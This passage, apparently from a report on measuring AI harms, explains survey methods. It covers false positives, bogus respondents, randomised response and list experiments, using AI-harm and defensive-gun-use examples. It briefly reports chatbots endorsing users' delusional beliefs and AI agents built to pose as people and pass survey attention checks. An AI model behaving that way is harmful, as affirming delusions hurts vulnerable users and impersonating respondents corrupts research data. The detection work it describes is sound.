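Although the study is about delusions, clinicians judged delusional beliefs to be clearly present in only 102 of the 185 accounts. Pairs of clinicians read each account separately and agreed on this 71% of the time, which is only moderate agreement after correcting for chance. Of the 102 accounts, the chatbot had endorsed the person's beliefs in 50, and the most common theme, a belief that the AI was conscious, appeared in 47. Across all 185 accounts, 57% described social isolation, 33% the breakdown of a relationship and 17% the loss of a job. Four accounts, all written by someone other than the chatbot user, described a suicide.

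The accounts describe in some detail how chatbot users' lives can deteriorate, but they don't show how often this happens. All 185 people or families chose to report harm, and nobody knows how many others suffered the same thing but never heard of the form. ChatGPT alone has about 900 million weekly users. Dividing 185 by that number gives about one in five million, which mainly reflects how few people know of the support group. The 55% with delusions is a share of the accounts, and treating it as a share of all chatbot users would be wrong by several orders of magnitude. Morrin and colleagues say their findings don't indicate prevalence or show that chatbots caused the harm.

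Even the proportions within the accounts depend on what the form asked. The version for relatives and friends asked directly whether the person had said that the AI was conscious, alive or real, and whether they had isolated themselves. A form that asked about money would probably have produced more reports of financial ruin. The researchers also point out that an outcome may have happened even if nobody mentioned it. For example, 55% of the first-hand accounts mention an earlier psychiatric diagnosis, compared with 9% of the others, perhaps because relatives didn't know about it or didn't think to include it.

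The researchers have ties to both sides of the dispute. Two of them receive OpenAI funding for unrelated work, and a third runs the support group.

### People whom surveys miss

People can't report a harm they don't know about, so the shopkeeper whose loan application a biased scoring model turned down is missing from both surveys and incident databases. In the UK survey, only 24% of people had heard of AI that assesses whether someone will repay a loan, and 18% had heard of AI that assesses eligibility for welfare benefits. The Ada Lovelace Institute and its partner asked about personal experience of chatbots but not of these systems, because people would probably find it difficult to say whether they had experienced them. The 67% therefore includes no wrongly refused loans or benefits. A broad question about online content can produce a high figure and still miss the AI decisions that harm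 people most.

Victims of fake sexual images may also be undercounted. Nicola Henry, who led the RMIT study, told The Queenslander that the true scale may be greater because some victims may never learn that the images exist. Asking perpetrators avoids this problem because they know what they did, although they may not admit it. Estimating the number of victims from the 3.2% of respondents who admitted creating, sharing or threatening to share such images would also require knowing how many people each of them targeted.

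Surveys of individuals miss people who have died, so a harm that kills its victims will look milder than it is. Some living people are too ill to recognise what is happening to them. In the 185 accounts, the share reporting a loss of insight was 38 percentage points higher among relatives and friends than among the affected people. Morrin and colleagues suggest that people in the middle of a delusion may be unable to recognise it, although relatives may also have written in about the more severe cases. A survey could ask respondents about their relatives as well as themselves, but several respondents might then report the same person.

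Adult surveys leave out children, and the RMIT question excluded anything that happened before respondents turned 18. The Australian survey of 1,894 people aged 16 to 18, reported in full in Cubitt, Logos and colleagues' *AI and non-AI facilitated online child sexual victimisation* (2026), fills some of that gap. At least one in 25 respondents had experienced online sexual victimisation involving AI before turning 18, or had a close friend who had, according to *AI now used in one in four cases of image-based child sexual abuse* (2026), a page on Australian MP Kate Chaney's website.

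The one-in-25 figure is hard to compare with any other because it includes respondents whose close friends were victims, as well as victims themselves. If each respondent has five close friends and knows what has happened to all of them, and cases are spread at random, the figure would mean that about 0.7% of teenagers had been victims themselves. If friends keep such things secret from each other, the true share would be higher. Chaney's page equates the finding to at least one young person in every final-year classroom, but that young person may only know a victim.

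Surveys also miss people who don't answer, who made up 38% of those invited to the UK survey. If none of them had met any of the four online harms, the share of all invited people who had would be about 42%, instead of the 67% found among respondents. If all of them had, it would be about 80%. The true share is presumably much closer to 67% than to either extreme. The possible error is proportionally larger for rarer harms. At the same response rate, a harm reported by 7% of respondents could have affected anywhere from 4% to 42% of those invited. These ranges don't account for people who refused to join the panel. The institutes acknowledge that people with few digital skills are probably underrepresented, and an online panel such as Sago's would miss people who are offline.

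Respondents can also decline to answer questions about a single topic. In the ten-country survey, 3.0% of Americans chose "prefer not to say" for every question about image abuse. Umbach and colleagues counted them in the total but not as victims. This hardly affects the 24% of Americans who reported some form of image abuse, but the group that declined to answer is larger than the 2.2% across all ten countries who reported deepfake pornography.

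### What each percentage counts

| Figure | Source | Share of whom | What it counts | Period covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 67% | Ada Lovelace Institute | UK adults | Meeting scams, deepfakes, false information or violent or hateful content that may have come from AI | Any time up to late 2024 |
| 58% | Ada Lovelace Institute | UK adults | Meeting fraud or scams that may have involved AI, with or without a loss | Any time up to late 2024 |
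| 7% | RMIT's survey, in Xinhua | Adults in Australia, Britain and the US | An AI-made intimate image that someone created, shared or threatened to release without consent | Since turning 18 |
| 8.0% | Umbach and colleagues | Adults in ten countries | A digitally altered nude or sexual image, made with or without AI | From age 18 to mid-2023 |
| 2.2% | Umbach and colleagues | The same adults in ten countries | Being a victim of "deepfake pornography" | Up to mid-2023 |
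| 22% | Rainie and Anderson | US chatbot users | Having felt manipulated | Up to May 2026 |
| 1 in 25 | Australian survey, in Kate Chaney | Australians aged 16 to 18 | Online sexual victimisation involving AI, of the respondent or a close friend | Before turning 18 |
| 55% | Morrin and colleagues | 185 accounts sent to a support group | Accounts in which clinicians found clear delusional beliefs | Accounts sent August 2025 to February 2026 |

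## Why can surveys overstate rare harms?

Some survey respondents report a harm that never happened to them. When a harm is rare, the people who could wrongly say yes far outnumber the victims who could wrongly say no. Even a small rate of wrong answers can therefore produce more false reports than true ones.

The size of the error depends on the question's sensitivity, which is the share of true victims who answer yes, and its specificity, which is the share of non-victims who answer no. A non-victim who answers yes is a false positive. The survey's result is then:

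observed share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)

Suppose 10,000 people answer a survey about a harm that has happened to 0.2% of them, and the survey has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%. Then 18 of the 20 victims say yes, but so do about 100 of the 9,980 non-victims. The survey result is about 1.18%, nearly six times the true rate, and roughly 85% of the people who say yes are not victims. If the true rate then doubles to 0.4%, 36 victims say yes along with the same 100 or so non-victims. The survey result rises by only 15%, to 1.36%, an increase that could easily be due to chance in a sample of this size.

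With the same error rates, the survey would understate any harm that had affected more than about 9% of people, because the victims it missed would outnumber the people it wrongly counted as victims. False positives hardly affect a figure as high as the UK survey's 67%, but they could account for most of the 1.2% of respondents in ten countries who said someone had made a deepfake of them.

A researcher who knew both error rates could calculate the true share from the observed one. But the result is very sensitive to specificity, and nobody knows the specificity of a question about AI harm to a tenth of a percentage point. An observed share of 1.18% implies a true share of 0.2% if specificity is 99%, 0.31% if it is 99.1%, and 0.09% if it is 98.9%.

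### The dispute over defensive gun use

Criminologists have argued over this arithmetic since the 1990s. In *The Illegitimacy of One-Sided Speculation*, Kleck and Gertz (1997) defended their telephone survey of nearly 5,000 US adults. In that survey, 1.33% reported using a gun to defend themselves in the past year, which scales up to 2.55 million uses a year across the population. The estimate from the government's National Crime Victimization Survey was about 116,000, according to the National Academies.

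David Hemenway, a public health researcher, argued in 1997 that false positives could explain the gap. *Gun Threats and Self-Defense Gun Use*, from the Harvard School of Public Health, summarises his argument. One of his examples assumes that only two people in the sample had really used a gun in self-defence. If 64 others, or 1.3% of the sample, wrongly said they had, the survey's estimate would be 33 times the true rate.

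Hemenway also compared the survey with outside records and found that its answers implied more defensive gun uses against burglars than the crime survey's total for burglaries of occupied homes. The answers implied, too, that defenders thought they had wounded or killed about 207,000 people a year, which Hemenway considered implausible given how many gunshot patients emergency rooms treat. According to WSKG (2018), a US public broadcaster, another critic, Philip Cook, pointed out that about as many Americans say aliens have abducted them as say they have used a gun in self-defense.

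Kleck and Gertz accepted that some of their respondents had given false reports, but argued that even more had probably concealed real ones. Many defensive gun uses involve an illegally held gun, which people may not want to mention to a stranger on the telephone. A respondent could conceal a case by answering "no" once, but had to give up to 19 consistent answers to invent one, and a supervisor called back everyone who reported a case. Kleck and Gertz also questioned the outside records, because doctors have to report gunshot wounds to the police and a wounded burglar may therefore avoid hospital.

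They offered their own table, in which 48 real gun users say yes, 48 say no and 10 other people falsely say yes. They calculated that the true rate would then be 45% higher than the measured rate. The table's numbers give a measured rate of 1.16%, not the 1.32% they state, but a survey with those false answers would still understate gun use.

Their evidence on concealment comes from studies that compared people's reports of drug use with hair or urine tests. Of 114 people under arrest, 85 tested positive for cocaine, and 61 of those had denied using it. None of the 29 who tested negative had claimed to use it. This is good evidence of low sensitivity but weak evidence about specificity, because finding no false claims among 29 people would be unsurprising even if 2% of non-users made them. In another study, of 86 people, 16 falsely denied using cocaine and one reported drug use that the hair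 test did not confirm. The group contained at most 70 non-users, so the false-positive rate was at least 1.4%. This is slightly higher than the rate required for Hemenway's example, although a single case is weak evidence.

The National Institute of Justice's *Guns in America* describes a second national survey that produced a comparable estimate of 2.45 million defensive gun uses, so the first survey's result was probably not a fluke. But Kleck wrote most of the second questionnaire, and if 1% of people wrongly say yes to such questions, the same error will appear in both surveys.

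The dispute is over about one percentage point of specificity. If specificity was 98.7%, nearly all the reported gun uses were false, and if it was 99.7%, about three-quarters were true. The survey can't show which figure is right. Hemenway's comparisons make the estimate of 2.55 million hard to believe, but the crime survey's figure may well be too low, because interviewers ask about self-defence only after someone has reported being a victim of a crime, and they never ask directly about guns.

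### Jokes, carelessness and paid fakes

Some people give false answers for fun. Kleck and Gertz themselves assumed that most people who report contact with alien spacecraft are joking with the interviewer. A larger problem today is people who take surveys for money and don't care what they answer. Polling researchers call them bogus respondents. They are concentrated in opt-in panels, which anyone can join and which usually pay a small amount per survey.

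In December 2023, an opt-in poll suggested that one in five young Americans thought the Holocaust was a myth. Undark's *Survey Trolls, Opt-In Polls, and the New Era of Survey Science* (2024) calls the result almost certainly wrong. Pew Research Center's *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results* reports that when Pew, a US polling organisation, asked a random sample the same question, 3% of adults under 30 agreed. In an earlier opt-in survey by Pew, 12% of respondents under 30 said they were licensed to operate a nuclear submarine.

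In *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, Mercer (2026) asked 11,114 opt-in respondents in November 2024 whether four impossible or very unlikely claims were true of them. About 10% said they had visited the International Space Station, 9% that they had received money in 2023 from a US agency that closed in 1920, and 8% that they had served on a Polar-class icebreaker, only two of which were ever built. 6% said they used Fizzypress, a social media platform that Pew had made up. Overall, 18% made at least one of these claims.

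These percentages are as large as many published figures for AI harm. RMIT's 7% for AI-made intimate images also came from opt-in online panels. Those panels may have had fewer bogus respondents than Pew's deliberately unscreened sample, but a 7% result from an unscreened opt-in sample could be entirely false positives. Bogus respondents may also help explain why more men than women reported the abuse, because men were nine percentage points more likely than women to endorse Mercer's impossible claims.

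Bogus respondents can also create a false trend if their number changes between surveys. Opt-in surveys by YouGov suggested that the share of churchgoing Christians among young adults in England and Wales had more than tripled between 2018 and 2024. Pew Research Center's *Has there been a Christian revival among young adults in the U.K.?* reports that in random samples of the same age group in Britain, the share was 8% in 2018 and 6% in 2024. The YouGov surveys' main result was a four-point rise, from 8% to 12% of all adults. Research Live's *YouGov church attendance report withdrawn due to fraudulent responses* reports that YouGov found enough fraudulent respondents in the 2024 data to shift that result by "a few points". The Bible Society, which had commissioned the surveys, withdrew its report in March 2026.

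### Answers written by AI

AI gives paid respondents a faster way to fake answers. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI agent that invented a person, remembered its earlier answers and typed with plausible mistakes. It passed 99.8% of standard attention checks, questions meant to catch people who aren't reading. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, objected that completing one survey is much easier than keeping a false identity on a platform that checks devices and tracks behaviour over time. They also criticised Westwood for not separating such agents from people who ask a chatbot for help. Two of the five critics have worked for or advised Prolific, a company that sells access to survey-takers.

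Estimates of how often survey participants get help from AI vary widely. In small surveys with 250 participants in total, Xu and Malkin (2026, *A Penny for Your Prompts*) found that under 10% of responses on Prolific were AI-assisted, compared with over 80% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk.

The best evidence comes from people's own chatbot records. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers who used ChatGPT at least weekly to the workers' 712,930 submissions across more than 127,000 studies. About 68% of the workers had used ChatGPT on at least one study, but only 1% of all submissions were assisted, and that share did not rise detectably in over three years. Just 21 workers accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions. The true rate among these workers could be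 higher, because most also used other AI services, whose records the team didn't have.

How often autonomous agents answer surveys depends heavily on the platform. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, gave the same tests to 893 respondents on seven platforms and to 211 people watched in person. Some tests checked for typing too regular to be human, and others hid instructions in transparent text that only software would read. Among the people watched in person, 2.4% failed at least one of the five best tests, compared with 6% on Prolific and 41% on Mechanical Turk. Some of the online failures may have been people who looked up answers or pasted text.

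AI-written answers don't always inflate a harm estimate. An AI agent answering as an ordinary person would probably say no to most questions about rare harms, which would lower the estimate. But if 5% of a sample were fake respondents of any kind, and one in five of them reported a harm, they would add one percentage point to the estimate. Questions about AI may be especially vulnerable to this distortion. Zhang and colleagues asked respondents how ethical it was to use AI to complete surveys, and those who had failed the tests approved of it much more. When the team removed them from the Mechanical Turk sample, its average approval rating fell from 2.33 to 1.22 and no longer differed significantly from that of the people watched in person.

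### Wrong dates and wrong culprits

Honest respondents produce false positives too. Someone who lost money to a voice-cloning scam 15 months ago may remember it as more recent and report it in a survey about the past 12 months. Survey researchers call this telescoping. Suppose 2% of people fall for such a scam each year, and a fifth of the previous year's victims misdate their loss to the current year. The survey would show 2.4%. Some people instead remember a recent loss as older than it is, which offsets part of the error. Telescoping matters much less for questions without a recent starting date, such as RMIT's question about everything since the respondent turned 18.

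Victims can also report the harm and its date correctly but wrongly attribute it to AI. Someone who sent money to a caller who sounded like their grandson usually can't tell whether the voice was synthetic or a human impression. As people hear more stories about voice cloning, more victims will probably blame it, so reported AI fraud could rise even if actual AI fraud stayed level.

Even specialists can misidentify the source of bad survey answers. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study, funded by Prolific, in which a detection tool flagged about 16% of 400 Mechanical Turk responses as possible chatbot work. The flagged answers showed poor comprehension, while real chatbots outperformed humans on nearly every measure, so the researchers concluded that the answers probably came from the simple scripts that fraudsters have used for years. The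 Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes an earlier investigation in which apparent bots turned out to be people abroad with little English who wanted the payment. Several of the 12 detection tests that Zhang and colleagues tried were useless because more than 16% of the people they watched in person failed them.

### Why totals of money lost are worse than counts

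A respondent who wrongly reports being harmed adds only one person to the count of victims but can add any amount to the estimated total loss. In *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys*, Florêncio and Herley (2011) examined surveys of cybercrime losses and found that a few very large answers dominated most of them. In some, unverified answers from one or two people accounted for more than half of the estimated total.

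Researchers usually estimate a population's total losses by adding up the losses that respondents report, dividing by the number of respondents and multiplying by the population. Florêncio and Herley (2016), in slides on the same work, compare trusting respondents' answers in this way to writing software that trusts whatever a user types, which security engineers would never accept.

The same thing could easily happen in a survey of AI losses. Suppose a company asks 2,000 US adults how much they lost to AI voice-clone fraud last year, and 20 report a loss. All 20 lost $500, but one mistakenly typed $50,000. With 260 million adults in the country, each respondent represents 130,000 people, so the survey puts national losses at $7.7 billion, and $6.5 billion of that comes from the mistyped answer. Without the error, the estimate would be $1.3 billion. The error doesn't change the estimated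 share of adults who lost money, which is 1% either way.

Underreporting can't cancel out this error, because nobody can report a loss below zero. A victim who hides a $500 loss lowers the estimate by only $65 million.

Even if everyone answered honestly, sampling could still distort the estimate, because a few people bear much of the loss. If one adult in a million lost $10 million, their losses would total $2.6 billion nationally. A survey of 2,000 people would almost certainly include none of these victims and estimate a total of zero. If it did include one, it would estimate $1.3 trillion. Dropping the largest answers protects against typing errors but also removes the victims who lost the most. The median loss among victims is safer to publish, but it can't be used to calculate a national total.

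### Removing false positives

Follow-up questions are the cheapest way to reduce false reports of harm. A survey can ask people who say yes what happened, when, what they lost and why they think AI was involved. This catches people who clicked yes carelessly and lets researchers exclude anyone who only saw a scam message. Follow-up questions can't identify victims who said no, and respondents paid per survey may learn that saying no shortens the survey. An AI agent answering the survey could also invent details and keep track of them, so Kleck and Gertz's 19 questions would be weaker protection online today than they were by telephone in the 1990s.

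Crime victimisation surveys use bounded interviews to deal with telescoping. Interviewers for the US crime survey return to the same households every six months and can check whether a reported burglary is one the household mentioned last time. An AI harm survey could do the same, but it would have to keep in touch with its respondents, and people who move house or lose patience drop out. A one-off survey can instead ask about harms since a memorable public event, which helps only if people remember the date of that event better than the date of their own loss.

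Researchers can remove many of the worst respondents by asking about impossible things. In Mercer's survey, 7% of all respondents answered yes to at least 10 of 15 yes/no questions, many of them about uncommon experiences. That figure fell to 1% after Pew removed everyone who claimed any of four impossible things, such as a trip to the space station. Nobody knows how many honest people Pew also removed, or how many bogus respondents remained.

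Removing bogus respondents didn't make every estimate more accurate. Before the removals, the survey showed Donald Trump and Kamala Harris tied in the 2024 presidential election, which Trump had won by about two points. Afterwards, it showed Harris ahead by three points. The genuine respondents included too many Harris supporters, and bogus respondents who claimed to have voted for Trump had partly offset that excess.

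Random sampling keeps out most respondents who fake answers for money, because people can't sign themselves up. In Pew Research Center's *Q&A* on the future of polling, Courtney Kennedy estimates that a fraudster running five AI accounts on opt-in panels could earn $30,000 a month, compared with $22 a month from Pew's randomly recruited panel. But random sampling doesn't stop respondents from misdating events or wrongly blaming AI, and Kleck and Gertz's disputed survey also used random sampling.

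Checking answers against records is the strongest remedy where records exist. In the example at the start of this section, researchers would need to check only the 118 people who said yes, out of 10,000, to find the 18 real victims among them. To find the two victims who said no, they would have to start from the records. US Census Bureau staff did this for crime by interviewing people who had reported crimes to the police, and found that some did not mention those crimes.

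Respondents also have to agree to be checked. Mercer tested a simpler check, which matched people to a national file of registered voters, and it made the data worse. About half the respondents refused to give their name and address, and those who refused were more honest on average than those who agreed. For AI fraud, a bank statement could confirm that the money left the account and when, but not whether the voice on the telephone was synthetic.

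## Do special designs for sensitive questions give truer answers?

Some people who have suffered or caused a harm will deny it in a survey because they are ashamed or afraid. Since the 1960s, researchers have tried to reduce this problem with designs that hide each person's answer, even from the interviewer, but still give an estimate for the whole sample. This gives respondents much less reason to lie. But these designs need far larger samples than a plain question, and careless or confused respondents can badly distort the results. For most AI harms, a plain question that people answer in private will probably give a more accurate estimate.

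### Who has something to hide?

Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020), in *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias*, argue that people misreport because a question is sensitive only when four conditions all hold. They must have someone in mind who might care about the answer, such as the interviewer, a spouse in the next room or the police. They must also think this person could learn the answer, believe they know which answer the person wants, and expect bad consequences for giving a different one.

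People who have made sexual deepfakes most clearly meet all four conditions, because admitting it could bring disgrace and, in some countries, prosecution. Someone who fell for a voice-clone scam or appears in a fake nude image risks embarrassment rather than punishment, and may find it much harder to tell an interviewer than to tick a box on a website.

Emotional dependence on a chatbot is a different problem, because some people won't admit it even to themselves. Blair and colleagues point out that hiding an answer from others does nothing to protect the respondent's self-image.

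Employees may hide that they used AI, especially if it led to an error. *New research shows honesty about AI use at work is backfiring*, by the software company Atlassian, reports an experiment in which nearly 1,000 US office workers judged an imaginary colleague. They were 24 percentage points less likely to recommend the colleague for an important project if the colleague had disclosed using AI, even though the work was identical. But workers can also exaggerate AI's part in an error. In the Work AI Institute's *Work AI Index* (2026), a survey of 6,000 people who work with digital tools, 28% blamed their own mistakes on AI. A survey of AI errors at work could therefore give a rate that is too low or too high.

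### Randomised response

Stanley Warner proposed the oldest of these designs, randomised response, in 1965. Suppose a survey asks about making sexual deepfakes. Each respondent spins a spinner that the interviewer can't see. It points to the statement "I have made a sexual deepfake" with probability p, and otherwise to "I have never made a sexual deepfake". The respondent says only whether the statement is true, so the interviewer doesn't know which statement the answer refers to.

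People who have made a deepfake say yes with probability p, and everyone else says yes with probability 1 − p. Researchers know p, so they can work backwards from the share of yeses:

estimated share = (share answering yes + p − 1) / (2p − 1)

Suppose that 100 of 2,000 respondents (5%) have made a deepfake and p is 0.75. About 75 of the 100 will say yes, and so will about 475 of the other 1,900, because the spinner gave them the opposite statement. That makes 550 yes answers, or 27.5%, and the formula gives (0.275 + 0.75 − 1) / 0.5, or 5%. Only 75 of the 550 people who said yes have made a deepfake, so a yes doesn't show that a particular person has made one. *Reconciling Privacy with Provenance for Language Model Watermarks* (2026), which applies the method to AI-written text, calls this protection "plausible deniability".

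The spinner also adds chance variation to the result. If s is the true share and n is the number of respondents, then:

standard error = √[(s(1 − s) + p(1 − p)/(2p − 1)²) / n]

A direct question has only the s(1 − s) part, which is 0.0475 in this example. The spinner adds 0.75, which raises the standard error from 0.5 percentage points to about 2.0. A typical survey with the spinner could put the share anywhere from 1% to 9%, while a direct question that everyone answered honestly would put it between 4% and 6%. Matching the direct question's precision would take about 17 times as many people, or nearly 34,000.

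Raising p to 0.9 would cut the standard error to about 1 point, but it would protect respondents less, because the chance that someone who answered yes had made a deepfake would rise from 14% to 32%.

Respondents also have to follow the instructions. Some will say "no" whatever the spinner shows, because "no" sounds safer. If a random 10% of the 2,000 respondents did this, the estimate would fall from 5% to −0.5%.

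### The list experiment

A list experiment asks people how many statements on a list apply to them, without asking which ones. Nguyen and Goto (2024), in *Unmasking academic cheating behavior in the artificial intelligence era*, used one at Thai Nguyen University in Vietnam. A control group of 457 students saw four harmless statements, such as one about planning to take summer courses. Another 467 students saw the same four and a fifth, that they had cheated in assignments or tests by using ChatGPT. The estimate is a simple subtraction:

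estimated share = average count with the sensitive statement − average count without it

The averages were 2.058 and 1.821, so an estimated 23.7% of students had cheated with ChatGPT.

This works if researchers assign people to the groups at random, everyone counts honestly, and the extra statement doesn't change how people respond to the others. Researchers also need to choose the harmless statements carefully, because a student who reports that all five statements are true has admitted to cheating.

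List experiments are even less precise than randomised response, because half the sample never sees the sensitive statement and the harmless statements add variation. Blair and colleagues calculate that, for something true of half the population, a list experiment needs 14 times as many people as a direct question to be equally precise. For a rarer harm, true of 5% of the population, their formula implies it would need roughly 65 times as many, and the standard error with 2,000 respondents would be about 4 percentage points. Researchers can roughly halve the required sample by giving everyone two lists, with the sensitive statement in only one of them.

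### The crosswise model

The crosswise model replaces the spinner with a fact about the respondent that the researchers don't know. Respondents see two statements together, for example "I have made a sexual deepfake" and "My mother was born in January, February or March". They report only whether their answers to the two would be the same or different.

The formula is the same as Warner's, except that p is now the chance that the birthday statement is true, about 0.25, and the share answering "same" replaces the share answering yes. If 5% of people have made a deepfake, 72.5% will answer "same", and (0.725 + 0.25 − 1) / (0.5 − 1) gives 5%. The estimate is as precise as one from the spinner with p at 0.75. The design is easier to use online, and Walzenbach and Hinz note in *Pouring water into wine* that it offers no obviously safe answer for nervous respondents.

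But people who don't read the question can badly distort its estimates. Someone who picks an answer at random says "same" half the time, so the formula treats a group of such people as if half had made deepfakes. If nobody in the sample had made one but 10% picked at random, the estimate would be 5%. *The Extended Crosswise Model Adjusted for Random Answering* (2024) offers a statistical correction, but any such correction depends on a good estimate of how many people answered at random.

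### Tests against known answers

Most studies of the crosswise model have judged it by whether it produces higher figures for embarrassing behaviour than a direct question. Walzenbach and Hinz criticise this assumption that "more is better". Random answers also raise the estimate for anything rare, so a higher figure may be less accurate. Stronger tests apply the model to cases where researchers already know the truth.

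One such case is a 2011 ballot measure in Mississippi that would have given embryos legal personhood. Polls suggested it would pass easily, but it failed. In *An Empirical Validation Study of Popular Survey Methodologies for Sensitive Questions*, Rosenfeld, Imai and Shapiro (2015) tested whether indirect questions would have come closer to the result. According to Pacific Standard's *Flipping Coins to Find the Truth*, they asked 2,655 voters how they had voted. They used a direct question, randomised response, a list experiment and an endorsement experiment, which infers people's views from how they react to a policy when they learn who supports it. PoliSciData, a political science teaching site, reports that all three indirect methods came closer to the official result than the direct question did, and that the list experiment was the most biased of the three.

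This is good evidence that the designs can work. But many people voted on each side, so the test doesn't show how well the designs measure something that has happened to 2% of people. Rosenfeld and colleagues also compared totals, in which false admissions and false denials can cancel out.

Höglinger and Jann (2018), in *More is not always better*, measured false negatives and false positives separately. They had 6,505 people on Mechanical Turk play dice games in which it was possible to cheat, asked them whether they had cheated, and compared the answers with what had happened. No version of randomised response did substantially better than a direct question. More cheats admitted cheating under the crosswise model, but it also wrongly classed more honest players as cheats.

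Höglinger had already found the same fault in a study with Andreas Diekmann. They asked about things that almost nobody has experienced, such as receiving a donated organ. The crosswise model's estimates should have been close to zero but were several percentage points higher. If RMIT's survey had used the crosswise model, an error of that size could have accounted for all of the 7% who reported AI-made intimate images.

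Bursztyn, Haaland and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Social Desirability Atlas* that methods meant to reduce dishonesty sometimes confuse respondents or make a question seem more sensitive. A person who has to use a spinner before answering, for example, may worry about why the question needs that precaution.

### How much do people hide?

Special designs usually improve answers less than researchers expect. Blair and colleagues collected 264 list experiments, conducted through 2017, that also had answers to a direct question. In the 196 where researchers expected people to hide something, direct questions gave estimates only 3.5 percentage points lower on average than the list experiments, according to the *Errata On Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020)*. The gap was 8.4 points for selling one's vote and about zero for several kinds of prejudice.

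The true average could be lower, because many researchers told the team they had found nothing and had not published. It could also be higher, because some people lie in list experiments too. Blair and colleagues cite a review in which 30–70% of clinically confirmed drug users under-reported their use, so concealment can be very common when an answer might get someone into trouble.

A special design is worthwhile only if concealment causes more error than the design adds by being less precise. With 2,000 respondents, a list experiment is expected to come closer to the truth than a direct question only if concealment lowers the direct answer by more than 3.9 points. Concealment of a rare harm often can't lower the answer that much. If 2% of people have made a deepfake and all of them deny it, the direct answer is 2 points too low.

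The table below applies the formulas of Warner and of Blair and colleagues to 2,000 respondents. It shows what share of affected people would have to deny the harm before each design beat a direct question. It assumes that everyone follows the design's instructions.

| True share affected | Randomised response (p = 0.75) | List experiment |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 98% | Never better |
| 5% | 39% | 79% |
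| 10% | 20% | 40% |
| 20% | 10% | 20% |

### Hidden AI use

Researchers have tried these designs on AI use, mostly among students. In the Vietnamese study, 9.6% of the control group admitted cheating with ChatGPT when Nguyen and Goto asked them directly, while the list experiment gave an estimate of 23.7%. The 14-point gap has a standard error of 7 points, so the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to 28 points.

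Students probably hid some cheating, because the university can expel repeat offenders, but they were open about their plans. When asked directly, 22.5% said they intended to cheat with ChatGPT, and the list estimate was 21.6%. The estimates for smaller groups were too imprecise to be useful. The estimate for women in later years was about 33%, which was 43 points higher than for newly enrolled women and so implies that about minus 10% of the newly enrolled women had cheated.

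Newton (2025), in *How vulnerable are UK universities to cheating with new GenAI tools?*, found a similar gap among UK undergraduates. Asked directly, 8.9% said they had cheated with AI in the past 12 months, while a list experiment gave 21.9%, with a standard error of 6.5 points. Fear of punishment may explain only a small part of the gap, because the direct question also offered the answer "I used them, but I don't know if it was cheating", which another 9.4% chose. The list didn't have that option, so many of these students may have counted the cheating statement as true.

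Newton's pilot also showed that people easily misread the task. One of the survey's attention checks used the same format, listing six statements, only the fifth of them true. Many students answered "5" instead of "1" because they gave the true statement's position in the list rather than counting how many were true.

Sehgal and colleagues ran a larger comparison on the survey platform Prolific. Of the 504 workers they asked directly, 11.3% said they had used AI to help complete a study. A double list experiment with another 1,996 workers gave an estimate of 14.2%, and chance could easily explain the difference.

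Both figures are probably far too low. About 63% of the workers in a follow-up survey used ChatGPT at least weekly. Among the weekly users whose chat histories the team examined, 68% had used it on a study. If the two groups of weekly users behaved alike, at least 43% of the surveyed workers should have said yes. Some workers may have forgotten using it once two years earlier, or may not have thought of that use as help. A list experiment can't correct either error, because in neither case are workers trying to hide anything.

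Another approach is to ask people about others. Ling, Kale and Imas (2026), in *Underreporting of AI use*, surveyed 338 university students about their own AI use and that of their peers. According to The Hechinger Report, an education news outlet, the figures were about 60% for themselves and 90% for their peers. The researchers suspect that shame kept the lower figure down, but students may also overestimate how much other people use AI, and we can't distinguish the two explanations from the answers alone.

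Questions about acquaintances are even harder to interpret when the behavior is rare. For *Assessing the Prevalence of AI-assisted Cheating in Programming Courses* (2025), researchers asked a class of about 120 at Georgia Tech whether they knew someone who had cheated. In a group that small, dozens of students could answer yes because of the same well-known cheater.

People often tell a stranger what they hide from their boss or teacher. In *Secret Use of Large Language Model (LLM)* (2024), 112 of 180 chatbot users (62%) said, when asked directly online, that they had kept their use secret from someone.

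Nobody appears to have used randomised response, a list experiment or the crosswise model to ask people whether AI has harmed them, or whether they have used it to harm anyone. *Hidden Topics* (2026) uses list experiments, but to question language models rather than people.

### Which AI harms justify these designs?

Making sexual deepfakes is the best candidate for these designs, because the people who do it know they have done it and have strong reasons to deny it. In RMIT's survey of about 7,200 people, 3.2% admitted to creating, sharing or threatening to share such images. If the true share were 6%, randomised response with the same number of respondents would have a standard error of about 1.1 percentage points, which is small enough to tell 6% from 3%. A single list experiment of that size would not be precise enough.

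Careless answers could still inflate the estimate. If 5% of respondents answered at random, it would rise from 6% to about 8%. Researchers should therefore recruit people at random rather than from an opt-in panel, and use the same design to ask about something impossible, such as a trip to the space station. If the estimate for the space station is 2%, the estimate for deepfakes is probably about 2 percentage points too high.

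A large employer might also use randomised response to ask its staff whether they have submitted work containing an AI error without disclosing that they used AI. Staff may not trust their employer's promise of anonymity, but they can see for themselves that a spinner or a pack of cards protects them. An outside researcher who doesn't collect names needs the method less.

For victims of scams and fake sexual images, a plain question on a private screen is usually better than a special design, because nobody can overhear the answer and no interviewer is there to embarrass the respondent. Clear wording may also matter more than secrecy. In the ten-country survey, 2.2% of people reported "deepfake pornography" and 8.0% reported a digitally altered sexual image. Part of that difference was real, but it is larger than the average gap Blair and colleagues found between direct questions and lists.

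Plain questions also work for measuring emotional dependence on chatbots, because someone who wouldn't call themselves dependent may readily say that they lost sleep or cancelled plans to keep talking to one.

Direct questions also let researchers follow up and check answers against records. The special designs allow neither, because researchers don't know which respondents are victims. No design can get victims to report harm they don't know about.

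## What has drug safety learned about missing reports?

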